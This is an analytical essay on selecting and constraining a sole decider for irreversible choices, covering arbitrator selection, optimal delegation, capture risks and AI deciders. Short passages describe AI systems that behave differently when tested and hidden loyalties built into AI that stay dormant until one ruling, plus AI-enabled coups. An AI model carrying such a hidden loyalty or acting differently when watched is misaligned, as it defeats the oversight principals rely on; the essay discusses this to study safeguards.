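Most employers find out how good people are by watching them work. This is much less useful for a decision that is made once and can't be undone. To be 95% sure that a decider makes a bad ruling less than once in a hundred, an observer would need to see about 300 comparable rulings, none of them bad. Humanity doesn't face hundreds of irreversible choices, and one bad ruling during the trial period would do the damage the trial was meant to prevent.

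Principals could try candidates out on smaller matters instead. Suppose trustworthy candidates always behave well in small cases and untrustworthy ones slip up one time in five. Then ten clean cases would raise the probability that a candidate is trustworthy from 0.90 to 0.99. But a candidate who wants the post for the sake of one ruling has every reason to behave perfectly until that ruling arrives. If he never slips while the stakes are low, ten thousand clean cases leave the probability at 0.90. (A similar problem arises with AI systems that behave differently when tested.)

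If a candidate once gave up real power when nobody could have forced him to, that is better evidence of trustworthiness than many years of good behaviour under supervision, because he could not have faked it without losing the power. Few candidates will have such a record, and those who do may not want the job.

### How opposed parties agree on one name

The principals discussed so far have all wanted the same kind of decider. Rival states would each prefer one who favors them, and whether they would accept any decider at all is a separate question. But unions and employers, who also distrust each other, regularly agree on a single arbitrator, a private judge whose ruling binds them both. They have developed several ways of choosing one.

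In alternate striking, the parties take turns crossing names off a list until one is left. For example, two sides might start with five names, ordered from the friendliest to one side to the friendliest to the other. If each side always crosses off the person who is worst for it, they end up with the middle name, who is neither side's best nor worst option.

Many arbitration agencies use a method called veto-rank, which *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) describes. Both sides receive the same list with an odd number of names. At the same time, each side vetoes just under half of the names and ranks the rest. The arbitrator with the best combined rank among those neither side vetoed gets the case, and a lottery breaks ties. With five names, each side has two vetoes, so at least one name always remains.

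If both sides answer truthfully, no other candidate would suit both of them better than the one chosen, and neither side gets someone it ranks in the bottom half. But a side can sometimes do better by lying. Suppose two parties, North and South, are choosing among candidates a, b, c, d and e. North prefers them in that order. South likes d best, then c, b and a. Both put e last because e is incompetent.

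| North vetoes | South vetoes | Who gets the case |
|---|---|---|
| d and e (truthful) | a and e (truthful) | b or c, by lottery |
| c and d | a and e (truthful) | b |
| d and e (truthful) | a and b | c |
| c and d | a and b | e |

North can do better by leaving e for South to veto and using the spare veto on c. South can reason the same way about b. If both do this, they veto everyone except e, the one candidate neither wanted.

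De Clippel and colleagues prove that no method in which both sides move at the same time can rule out bad results of this kind. They propose shortlisting, in which one side picks just over half of the names and the other side chooses from those. In the example, North's best shortlist is a, b and e, from which South takes b. South can't do worse than its third choice, since any three names out of five must include at least one of its top three. If South drew up the shortlist, c would get the case instead, so e isn't chosen whichever side goes first. Going first is an advantage here, so the parties might toss a coin for it.

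They then tested both methods in a laboratory with real money. Under veto-rank, participants answered untruthfully in most cases, often for strategic reasons. For example, many didn't rank their favourite first when it was the other side's worst option. Shortlisting did better, although no agency was using it. But the theory assumes that each side knows the other's preferences. That is reasonable for a union and an employer who have dealt with each other for years, but less so for governments filling a post that has never existed.

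All of these methods also require both sides to know the candidates about equally well. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 disputes between American investors and their brokers. Both sides strike names from a randomly generated list, but brokerage firms keep private notes on the arbitrators, while most customers know nothing about them. Arbitrators friendly to the industry were 50% more likely to get the case than those friendly to consumers. Since arbitrators earn money only when chosen, they have a reason to become friendlier to the firms, which biases the whole pool. Egan and colleagues estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000, with about 40% of the increase coming from removing the pool's bias toward the firms.

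Like the brokerage firms, a state with a much better intelligence service would know which names to strike, and ambitious candidates would know that its notes on them mattered. Raising the decider's pay might make this worse. In the model that Egan and colleagues fitted to the arbitration cases, doubling arbitrators' fees cuts the average award to consumers by $45,000, because arbitrators then have more reason to please the firms.

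### The pull towards the middle

When both sides are well informed, the same wish to be hired pushes arbitrators towards neutrality. The economist Orley Ashenfelter and his co-authors argued in 1992 that each side will reject any arbitrator known to favour the other, so those who remain rule much alike. *Examing arbitrator exchangeability in Major League Baseball* (Marburger, 2018) describes the same idea, that arbitrators who hope to be hired again make decisions similar to those of other arbitrators.

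Arbitrators may also split disputes down the middle, which is different from ruling like their colleagues. In *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, Bloom found that they tended to settle halfway between the two sides' final offers, with almost no sign that the facts of the case mattered, but much of the variation in awards remained unexplained. In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, Farber and Bazerman propose a model in which arbitrators weigh the offers against the award that the facts alone would justify.

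An arbitrator who splits the difference between two offers rewards exaggeration. If a union asks for a 6% rise and the employer offers 2%, the midpoint is 4%, but if the union asks for 10%, it gets 6%. One remedy is final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must pick one side's offer unchanged. In *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, Ashenfelter and Bloom found that unions won a high proportion of the final-offer cases in New Jersey police pay disputes. Yet the arbitrators seem to have been impartial and to have applied the same standards as when they could set any figure. So a decider who mostly rules for one side isn't necessarily biased.

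For a sole decider, the pull towards the middle has drawbacks as well as benefits. An irreversible step often allows no compromise, so a decider who wanted reappointment might instead approve one bloc's project this year and the other's next year, whatever their merits. Limiting the decider to a single term would remove that temptation, but it would also remove the main reason arbitrators have for staying neutral. The principals would then have to rely on the decider's own fairness.

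### Choosing by lot

Drawing a name at random avoids adverse selection if everyone is entered and the winner agrees to serve. Nobody can campaign for the post, and nobody knows whom to bribe until the draw is over. Like choosing the tallest member of the group, a random draw is also unrelated to how optimistic people are. Althaus and Baumann note that leaders chosen by lot are exactly as likely to be malevolent as the population at large. That may be better than fierce competition if competition favours the ruthless, but a good selection procedure could do better still.

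Choosing by lottery sacrifices some skill. In Bessey's experiment, leaders drawn by chance gave about half as many correct answers as the quiz winners. A lottery also sacrifices balance, because a draw from five names gives each of the two extreme candidates a one-in-five chance, while alternate striking would have removed both. Random appointment doesn't seem to make people honest either. When Grosch and colleagues had a lottery pick the leaders in a control group of 118 students, about 32% lied for the team, compared with 28% where people could apply.

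The most serious drawback of drawing a single person by lot is the risk of picking someone unsuitable. If 3% of people have traits that ought to rule them out, there is a 3% chance that the person drawn has them. For a panel of five drawn by lot and deciding by majority, the chance that three or more members have them is about 1 in 3,900. This lower risk is a good reason to prefer a panel to one person, and the panel would still count as a sole decider.

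The principals could also combine the methods. They could test people who haven't applied, let each side veto a few of those who pass, and draw lots among the rest. With the test in the Bayes example, each person in the draw would have a 0.98 probability of being trustworthy, and campaigning would be far less useful. But someone would still have to write the test and keep the list of candidates, and a party that controlled either could bias the result without tampering with the draw.

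## When the decider's aims differ, and how wide its mandate should be

Even a decider that has passed every test will not want exactly what its principals want. It will probably also know more than they do, which is much of the reason for appointing it. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principals can't check each ruling against the facts, because only the decider has them, so a self-serving ruling may look just like an honest one. But they can settle in advance which rulings they will allow.

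### A decider who wants a little more

Suppose the world's governments have agreed to cool the planet with aerosols, but not by how much. The right amount is between 0 and 1°C, and the principals consider every value in that range equally likely. The decider can work out the right amount, but always prefers b degrees more cooling. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual cooling and the amount it prefers, so a gap twice as large is four times as bad.

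If the principals decide for themselves without information, their best choice is 0.5 and their average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If they give the decider full discretion, it overshoots by b every time and they lose b². Full discretion therefore beats an uninformed guess if b is below about 0.29.

The principals can do better still by capping the amount. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace this model to Bengt Holmström, who proved in 1977 that under these assumptions the best rule lets the agent choose freely within an interval. Melumad and Shibano extended the proof in 1991 to agents whose bias varies with the circumstances. They found that an interval remains best unless the bias varies a great deal, in which case the principal should offer two options. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out more general conditions for an interval to be best,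 which hold when the two sides' aims are close enough.

Under a cap of c, the decider picks the amount it prefers when the right amount is below c − b, and picks c otherwise. The principals' average loss is b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3. This is smallest when c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − 4b³/3.

| Decider's bias (b) | Loss with full discretion | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
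| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.2, the cap of 0.8 takes effect whenever the right amount is above 0.6. The average of the amounts between 0.6 and 1 is 0.8, so the cap is what the principals would choose if they knew only that the right amount was in that range. Without a cap, a decider with a bias of 0.3 or 0.4 would do worse than an uninformed guess, but it is still worth having under a cap. At 0.5 the decider always chooses the cap, so its knowledge makes no difference.

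If the right amount is 0.95, the cap forbids going above 0.8 even though the decider and the principals would both prefer more. The principals still have to keep the cap, because if they raised it whenever the decider reported an emergency, the decider would report one every time it wanted more than 0.8.

They also have to guess the bias before setting the cap. If they fear a bias of 0.4 and set the cap at 0.6, but the true bias is only 0.2, they lose 0.040, which is no better than having no cap. If they expect 0.2 and the true bias is 0.4, they lose 0.088, slightly more than if they had decided alone. They might instead offer candidates a choice of terms, hoping to learn who is biased from what they choose. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that if the principal minds large errors enough, this doesn't help, and the best rule is one cap for everybody.

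The best rule depends just as much on which amounts are likely. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example equivalent to one in which the bias is 0.1 and the right amount is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9. If the principals allow only those two amounts, the decider picks the right one in both cases, whereas the best cap loses 0.005 on average. A short list of permitted answers can therefore work better than a range.

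He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, drop the probabilities and look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. By that standard, no fixed cap improves on full discretion if the bias is 0.5 or less. A better rule combines a low default that is always available, a forbidden gap just above it, and then a range of larger amounts whose limits the principals draw by lot. Because of the gap, the decider leaves the default only when the case for a larger step is strong. This rule cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.17 when the bias is 0.5, but only from 0.040 to 0.039 when the bias is 0.2, so the added complexity is hardly justified for a decider whose aims are roughly aligned with the principals'.

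### Choosing a different aim on purpose

In all these models the principals would like the bias to be zero, but the best-known argument for wanting some bias comes from central banking. A government that controls the money supply is tempted to let prices rise a little faster than people expect, because the surprise raises employment for a while. But firms and workers anticipate this when they set wages, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no more jobs. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) shows that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. People know that this banker won't create surprise inflation, so they don't set wages in anticipation of it.

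But after a large supply shock, such as a jump in the oil price, this kind of banker lets employment swing too much in order to keep prices steady. Rogoff therefore finds that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

A long reflection involves a similar temptation. Each generation might agree that humanity should wait before settling the galaxy, but also want to be the generation that goes. A decider that dislikes irreversible steps more than the public does would resist that temptation. As in Rogoff's model, it would also sometimes refuse to act when it should, for instance if the only defence against some new danger were irreversible.

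Economists have since found a way to get most of the benefit without appointing someone with unusual preferences. *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* compares Rogoff's banker with one who shares society's priorities but is told to aim for lower inflation than society wants. If unemployment doesn't persist from one period to the next, the lower target is better, because it reduces inflation without the extra swings in employment. That suggests writing the caution into the mandate and hiring someone with ordinary preferences. Unfortunately, the principals can look up the inflation rate but not how highly a decider rated, for example, a starship. If they can't check whether the decider applied a strict standard, they have more reason to want one who is strict by temperament.

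A small difference in aims may also make a decider work harder. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent starts out uninformed and investigating takes effort. The principal can encourage the agent to investigate by forbidding the choice it would make if it stayed uninformed. If the principal would also prefer that choice without more information, forbidding it hurts her too. If her preferred choice is slightly different, the ban hurts her less, and for some levels of effort that investigating requires, she does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one.

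*Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) reaches a related result about beliefs. The best agent is often less certain than the principal about what to do. If the principal is nearly sure that a step is safe, an equally confident decider will approve it without investigating, while a more doubtful one will examine the alternatives first.

### Following wishes or following a charge

Rogoff's banker is a trustee, while the decider in the aerosol example is an ordinary agent. An agent tries to do what its principals want, so it is at fault when its rulings differ from their wishes. A trustee must carry out an assigned task, such as keeping prices stable or managing a child's inheritance, even when the people who assigned the task would now prefer something else. When a legislature complains about its central bank's high interest rates, the arrangement may be working as intended.

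Suppose that, 3,000 years into a long reflection, 70% of people want to launch the starships. An agent of the living would approve the launch, but a trustee charged with keeping humanity's options open until certain moral questions were settled would refuse if those questions were still unsettled. The trustee seems better suited to irreversible choices, since most of the people affected have not been born and have no wishes to consult.

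But somebody has to write the trustee's charge, and it will be vague where it matters most. A trustee who misreads its charge can dismiss every complaint as the kind of pressure it was appointed to resist, whereas an agent's principals will soon tell it if it has misread their wishes. So a trustee needs a narrower mandate than an agent does, or at least a more precise one.

### When the answer is a single yes or no

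The aerosol example asks how much. Most irreversible decisions ask whether, and a yes or no leaves nothing to cap.

In one way this makes a small bias less harmful, because the bias changes only the close calls. Suppose the true value of a step is equally likely to be anything between −1 and +1, and the decider knows it exactly but approves whatever is above −0.2. It will wrongly approve one proposal in ten, all of them only slightly harmful, for an average loss of 0.01 per proposal. Principals who knew nothing and refused everything would lose 0.25 per proposal on average. But if the decider stands to gain an empire from the step, its bias may be as large as the harm, and it could then approve a very harmful step.

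Xu (2024) gives a more general condition in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*. Delegating a yes-or-no decision helps only if the agent's private information could lead it to either answer, and the principal would agree with the agent in either case if she had the same information.

Suppose the principals would approve a step only if they were at least 90% sure it was safe, because an unsafe step does nine times as much harm as a safe one does good. The decider would approve it if it were at least 60% sure. Everybody starts at 50%, so without further information neither the principals nor the decider would approve the step. The decider then runs a private study, which is equally likely to raise or lower its confidence.

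| Decider's confidence after the study | What it does | Average effect on the principals |
|---|---|---|
| 45% or 55% | Always refuses | 0 |
| 20% or 80% | Approves at 80% | −0.50 |
| 5% or 95% | Approves at 95% | +0.25 |

The second study is better than the first but leaves the principals worse off, because it makes the decider confident enough to meet its own standard for acting but not theirs. Xu proves that this can happen whenever the principals lean towards the answer the agent likes less. Principals should usually lean towards no on irreversible steps, so an eager decider may be more dangerous with fairly good information than with poor information.

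One-time decisions also remove the usual means of keeping an agent honest. In Alonso and Matouschek's *Relational Delegation*, the principal deals with one agent after another, and the right amount of discretion depends on how much she cares about the future. A principal who will face the same kind of choice again has a reason to respect an agent's discretion today, and in an ordinary job the agent has a reason not to abuse it. Neither reason applies to a final ruling on whether to release a self-spreading organism, because the two sides will have no later decisions to make together.

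Bundling decisions can help too. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that an agent with a bias of 0.5 or more can be worth trusting with two decisions, even though it would be useless for one. The principal fixes the sum of the two actions and lets the agent divide it, so the agent can't raise both as it would like. A research council does something similar when it gives a panel money for three grants out of ten applications. But humanity doesn't face irreversible choices in batches, and it would be odd to require a decider to approve a fixed number of them.

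*Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) has the model closest to the long reflection. A principal must decide when to take a step, and a better-informed agent prefers to take it either earlier or later than she does. If the agent prefers later, she can keep the decision and listen to its advice. By the time the agent recommends acting, the moment she would have chosen has passed. She can't go back, so she follows the advice, and because the agent knows this, it advises her honestly. If the agent prefers earlier, she will always be tempted to wait a bit longer than it recommends. The agent then has no reason to be candid, and handing it the decision may work better, provided its bias is small.

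On this reasoning, a party more patient than humanity needs to be heard but doesn't need the final say. But in the model, a single principal controls the step. With twenty states able to launch, the least patient one could ignore a patient adviser, so the adviser would need at least the power to hold it back.

The weight these results deserve is open to dispute. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a 2020 essay, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that such results don't transfer easily to advanced AI, because economists rarely model an agent more intelligent than its principal and the models are brittle. The aerosol example shows this brittleness even without AI, since the best rule changed from a cap to a list of two amounts to a partly random range when only the principals' knowledge of the probabilities changed. Lessons that hold across such changes are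 safer, such as giving less discretion to a decider whose aims are further from the principals'.

### Deciding whether an AI is aligned enough

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, take up the question for AI systems. Their principals have to decide whether handing over a decision is a good bet while unsure about the agent's beliefs and aims, whereas principals in the older models know how biased the agent is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives one reason the uncertainty may be hard to remove: AI agents may come to act for several people or organizations, or for other AI agents, whose objectives nobody has disclosed.

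The framework has three parts: how good the agent's beliefs are (accuracy), how closely its aims match the principal's (alignment), and the range of options open to it (reach). Herrmann and colleagues distinguish between trusting an agent with every possible decision and trusting it with some.

The first kind of trust is extremely demanding. They prove that a principal should hand over every decision only if, on learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would adopt its preferences in every case. If any disagreement would remain, however small, there is some decision on which the agent would choose against her preferences. But she can trust an agent with one type of decision despite a good deal of disagreement. In their example, a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60% on days when it is certain to rain and at 40% on days when it is certain not to. A principal who knows this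 would often want to bet more boldly than he does. But if she has no information of her own, she never does worse by letting him decide whether to take a bet on rain, whatever its price.

Another example shows how different aims can outweigh better information. Alice can open a box worth −5, 3 or 8 to her, each equally likely. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box doesn't hold, and if he wanted what she wants, his choices would give her 2.33 on average. But he values opening it at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal chances, which lowers her average to 1.92. His information adds 0.33 to her average and his different preferences subtract 0.42, so she should keep the decision.

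In a third case the box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice would refuse it. Bob is more averse to risk than she is and charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should hire him, but they use a score that counts every avoided loss as a gain. In money, his choices earn her about $23 on average before the fee, so hiring him leaves her about $27 worse off than if she refused the box. She would gain on average only if he charged less than about $23.

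Reach can outweigh both of the other ingredients. If Bob can open good boxes that Alice can't, she may do well to delegate even if he is no wiser than she is and somewhat selfish. But extra reach can also make things much worse if the new boxes are bad. A sole decider that could think up new irreversible steps, as an advanced AI might, would face questions its principals had not imagined when they appointed it. A mandate that lists the questions it may settle would limit this risk.

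As Herrmann and colleagues note, a principal can learn less by trial and error as the stakes rise. For a one-time decision, she can rely only on her prior judgment of the agent's accuracy, alignment and reach, and the framework doesn't provide a way to form that judgment.

### Narrower mandates

If broad trust needs nearly perfect alignment and narrow trust doesn't, the obvious response is to give the decider less to decide. The model of the unilateralist's curse gives a rough idea of the effects of different limits. The harmful step, the good step and the size of the errors are the same as in the earlier calculations.

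| Mandate | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One decider, full final say | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Veto only, over steps that any of five actors may start | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Delay only, after which any of the five may act | 0.34 | over 0.99 |
| One decider who waits for twice the evidence | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Two independent keys | 0.025 | 0.71 |
| Two keys with errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

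With only a veto, the decider can stop a step but can't order one. A harmful step then goes ahead only if at least one of the five actors and the decider both misjudge it. More importantly, a veto limits what a decider with bad aims can do. With full powers it could order a catastrophe, but with a veto it can at worst approve everything, which returns the world to the 0.58 it would have faced with no decider. It could also refuse everything or, probably more likely, demand favours in exchange for its consent. A refusal normally leaves the choice open for later, except in cases like an approaching asteroid, where blocking the only defence is also irreversible.

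The power to delay is weaker. In the table, each of the five actors uses the delay to double its evidence and then decides for itself. The chance of harm falls from 0.58 to 0.34, which is still double the chance under a single decider with full powers. If the actors instead pooled their estimates during the delay and followed the average, the chance would be below 0.02. The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 succeeded in this way, since the scientists used the pause to agree on rules. The power to delay also does little damage if the decider has the wrong aims, provided that it can delay each proposal only once.

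In the table, only waiting for more evidence before a final ruling reduces both kinds of mistake compared with one immediate decision. It does so because the decider combines the new evidence with the old. If the decider just asked itself the question again and acted on the first yes, the risk would rise, as it does with any repeated review.

Expiring powers end on a fixed date unless the principals renew them. This matters most when the principals are rivals, because if ending the mandate took a joint decision, any state that liked the rulings could keep the decider in place by withholding agreement. Expiry doesn't prevent a disastrous approval on the first day, and it might tempt a departing decider to push through a favourite project on the last. One remedy is to make approvals expire as well, so that if nobody has launched within two years, the next decider looks at the evidence afresh.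 However, a short deadline would encourage people to hurry.

A second key works like Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, in which a step needs two approvals. If the two keyholders' errors are independent, the chance that both approve the harmful step is 0.16 × 0.16, or 0.025, and the chance that both approve the good one is 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.71. A single decider could also lower its chance of approving the harmful step to 0.025 by being stricter, but its chance of approving the good step would then be only 0.52. Two keys therefore give the same safety while blocking far fewer good steps. They also protect against bad character, because if each keyholder has a 2% chance of being untrustworthy and the principals chose them separately, both are untrustworthy in only 1 case in 2,500.

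If the keyholders' errors are not independent but have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a harmful approval rises from 0.025 to 0.06. Even keyholders with different training and data may agree because of the procedure. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal right to sign off. If an AI holds the first key, picks the evidence and writes the summary, the person with the second key may agree nearly every time without making their own judgment. The second keyholder would need its own staff and access to the data, and ideally would record an opinion before hearing the first keyholder's.

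Two keyholders are not a sole decider unless the pair counts as a single institution. They also bring back a mild form of the problem with vetoes, since they reject the good step 29 times in 100. That drawback seems acceptable for the worst irreversible steps.

### The mpox declaration of 2022

The Director-General of the World Health Organization is a sole decider of a limited kind. Under the International Health Regulations, only the Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The Director-General must consider the advice of an expert committee, information from countries, the legal criteria, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with traffic.

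In June 2022 the committee agreed that the spread of mpox, then called monkeypox, was not such an emergency. It met again on 21 July, with 15 of its 16 members present. By then WHO had counted more than 14,000 cases in 72 countries, up from about 3,000 in 47. According to WHO (2022), members in favour of declaring an emergency thought the outbreak met all three legal criteria and that a declaration would bring money and coordination. Those against thought the disease was mild and largely confined to men with many male partners, and feared a declaration would increase the stigma against these men.

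The committee could not reach a consensus, and on 23 July the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency. He told journalists that nine members had been against and six in favour (WHO, 2022). This was an informal count of members' views rather than a formal vote, because the committee's job is to advise. The same exercise in June had come out at eleven to three against. A journalist at the briefing said the July declaration was the first under the 2005 regulations that the committee had not recommended, and a senior WHO official did not contradict him or her.

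Tedros overruled a majority of nine to six, though he called himself a "tie-breaker". The official beside him said that he was not going against the committee, because it had reached no consensus. Whoever weighs the advice can also decide how to describe it, and the regulations left him free to do both. But WHO published the members' reasons and he disclosed the count, so anyone could see how he had used that freedom.

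His power was also limited in ways that would have contained a mistake. A declaration lets him issue recommendations, such as offering vaccines to people at high risk, but no country has to follow them. Under the regulations, they lapse after three months unless he renews them. The Pan American Health Organization's notice *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022) reports that the committee reconvened on 20 October and this time agreed that mpox still qualified as an emergency. That consensus doesn't prove that Tedros was right in July, since the members had three more months of evidence. WHO ended the emergency in May 2023. If Tedros had been wrong in July, the declaration would have wasted some money and public attention and perhaps caused a good deal of stigma, and he could have withdrawn it within weeks.

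## Capture and breakdown when everything depends on one decider

Controlling Tedros's mpox ruling would have gained anyone fairly little, since no country had to follow his recommendations. Controlling the final decision on releasing a new organism or settling other star systems would be worth a great deal. People who wanted a particular answer could try to persuade the decider, but they could also bribe or threaten it, choose its staff, or replace it with their own candidate. Even if nobody interfered, the decider could fall ill, die or malfunction.

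### The prize and the odds of capture

Suppose an outsider has a 10% chance of capturing any given actor, and capturing one doesn't make the next any easier. The table shows how often the outsider could dictate the answer if every actor it failed to capture wanted the opposite.

| Who settles the question | Chance of forcing a yes | Chance of forcing a no |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
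| A sole decider | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A majority of five | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| All five together | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

An outsider who wants the step taken is most likely to succeed when any of the five may take it, because capturing one of them is enough. A sole decider cuts that chance from 0.41 to 0.10, but also creates an office from which one party could forbid the step to everybody or sell permission to take it. Requiring a majority of the five is safer, since an outsider would need at least three members to get the step either taken or blocked. The probability of capturing three or more is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.009.

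The 10% won't stay fixed, though, because people try harder when there is more to win. In a standard economic model of contests, an attacker who spends x against a defence of d succeeds with probability x/(x + d). If control is worth V to the attacker, the attacker does best by spending √(Vd) − d, which gives a 1 − √(d/V) chance of success. With $1 billion of protection around a prize worth $4 billion, the attacker spends $1 billion and wins half the time. If the prize is worth $100 billion, the attacker spends $9 billion and wins 90% of the time. To hold that chance at 10%, the principals would have to spend $81 billion. Real protection is probably cheaper, because the formula leaves out the punishment that a failed captor faces, but security that is good enough for a minor office would still be far too weak for this one.

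Bribing a majority of a five-member council costs more than bribing one person, but not always three times as much. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó described how to buy a committee cheaply. The briber promises each member a large payment if her yes vote is decisive and a token payment if it isn't. A member who cares only about the outcome should accept, because the large payment would more than make up for the bad outcome, and a vote that isn't decisive earns her the token without changing the result. If all five accept, the step passes five to none, so no single vote is decisive and the briber owes only the five token payments. The scheme is harder to carry out when ballots are secret or members would be ashamed to take the money.

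The 0.009 probability of capturing a majority also depends on the five members having separate weaknesses. Suppose half of each member's 10% risk comes from something they share, such as one supplier of secure phones or one AI model that drafts all their briefings. Each member is as easy to capture as before, but the probability that an outsider captures a majority rises to 0.051. Adding more members can't bring it below 0.05, the probability that a single attack reaches everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises the same concern about essential institutions that rely on shared models or infrastructure, since their failures may be correlated. Five copies of one AI system would be an extreme case, because whatever captured one copy would capture them all.

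### Small risks over a long term

If a single decider has a 1% risk of capture each year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Over a long reflection of ten thousand years, capture is almost certain. Keeping the total risk below 1% for ten thousand years would require an annual risk of about one in a million. No human institution has lasted long enough to show that it could meet that standard.

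In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) apply the same formula to the number of decisions instead of the number of years. If an AI system makes a million decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is again 63%. They note that organizations often mistake a low error rate for a low overall risk. A decider that settled a few major questions in a century would face less of this cumulative risk than one that approved thousands of smaller ones.

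The 63% figure is the chance of at least one capture in a century, but the danger also depends on how long each capture lasts. If the principals take two years on average to discover and remove a captor, a decider with a 1% annual risk of capture is under outside control about 2% of the time. If there is one irreversible ruling every ten years, the chance that a captor makes at least one of the century's ten rulings is 18%. The real chance would be higher, because a captor would try hardest just before a ruling it cared about. Halving the time it takes to discover and remove a captor helps about as much as halving the annual risk.

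### Routes to the decider

Whoever appoints the decider can capture the post without bribery by picking someone who already agrees with them. This kind of capture is hard to prove because the decider's rulings would be sincere. The choice of a deputy deserves as much suspicion, since the deputy may inherit the post.

Someone who controls what the decider reads can mislead even an honest decider, so no test of the decider's character would prevent this. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a sole decider approves the harmful step 16 times in 100. If an aide collects five independent reports on the step and passes on only the most favourable one, a decider who takes it for an ordinary report and follows it will approve the harmful step 58 times in 100. That is the same rate as if any of the five report writers could have acted alone.

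Controlling a decider's funding is a slower way to capture it. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will", and the US constitution forbids Congress to cut a sitting judge's pay. A decider with its own endowment would be hard to pressure through money, though it would also be harder for the principals to control.

A successful threat costs very little and leaves no payment to trace. It can target the decider's family or home country as well as the decider. Everybody knows how a sole decider ruled, whereas council members can keep their individual votes secret by using a secret ballot.

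An AI decider has no family and needs no salary, but its developers and operators could still change its rulings. Developers choose its training data, and operators write its standing instructions, select the documents it reads and install its updates. Someone who stole a copy could also test thousands of versions of an argument on it in private, then submit one that produced the desired answer to the real decider. This isn't possible with a human judge, who can't be copied. Even if nobody had tampered with the AI decider, a rival state might reject it on suspicion alone.

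### Hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group might use advanced AI to take over a country. AXRP's podcast interview with Davidson, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), describes the subject as "the threat of humans using AI to stage a coup", which is a separate danger from AI systems seizing power for themselves.

Someone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and the attempt may fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do those people's work, their refusal is less of an obstacle. A head of government or of an AI company might openly deploy systems that obey nobody else. A developer or an intruder might also build a hidden loyalty into a system, so that it behaves normally in testing but later acts for whoever it secretly serves. If AI systems help to build their successors,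 they could pass that loyalty on. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves.

A hidden loyalty in a sole decider would be unusually valuable to whoever it served, because they would not need a coup. The decider would issue its rulings through the proper channel, and principals who had promised to accept them would help carry them out. It could rule honestly for decades and act on the loyalty only once. A human candidate could also behave perfectly while the stakes were low, but an AI might have been built by the person who benefits.

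It is unclear how likely this is. The culprit would have to install the loyalty without colleagues noticing, and the loyalty would have to survive later training. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules that forbid AI systems to help with coups, and access to the strongest systems for more than one party. A plotter who replaces people with AI systems to seize power also takes a large risk, because he has few people left to restrain those systems if they turn out to have other aims.

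Shu and Wei would make loyalty matter less by limiting what any AI system can do. Under their scheme, AI systems have no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or computing clusters, and no ability to expand their own permissions without outside approval. An AI sole decider would break the first limit. Shu and Wei offer a proof that under all three limits the strongest centre of control stays human, but this is almost true by definition. Keeping the limits in place is the hard part. Their own analysis suggests that competitive pressure leads organizations to send more and more work to whatever is fastest and cheapest, and human review becomes a formality.

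### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and oversee public procurement. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he promised that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

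Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). When Rama presented his new government to parliament, opposition lawmakers banged on their tables and the session ended after 25 minutes. The government's programme passed anyway, with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber (Fortune, 2025).

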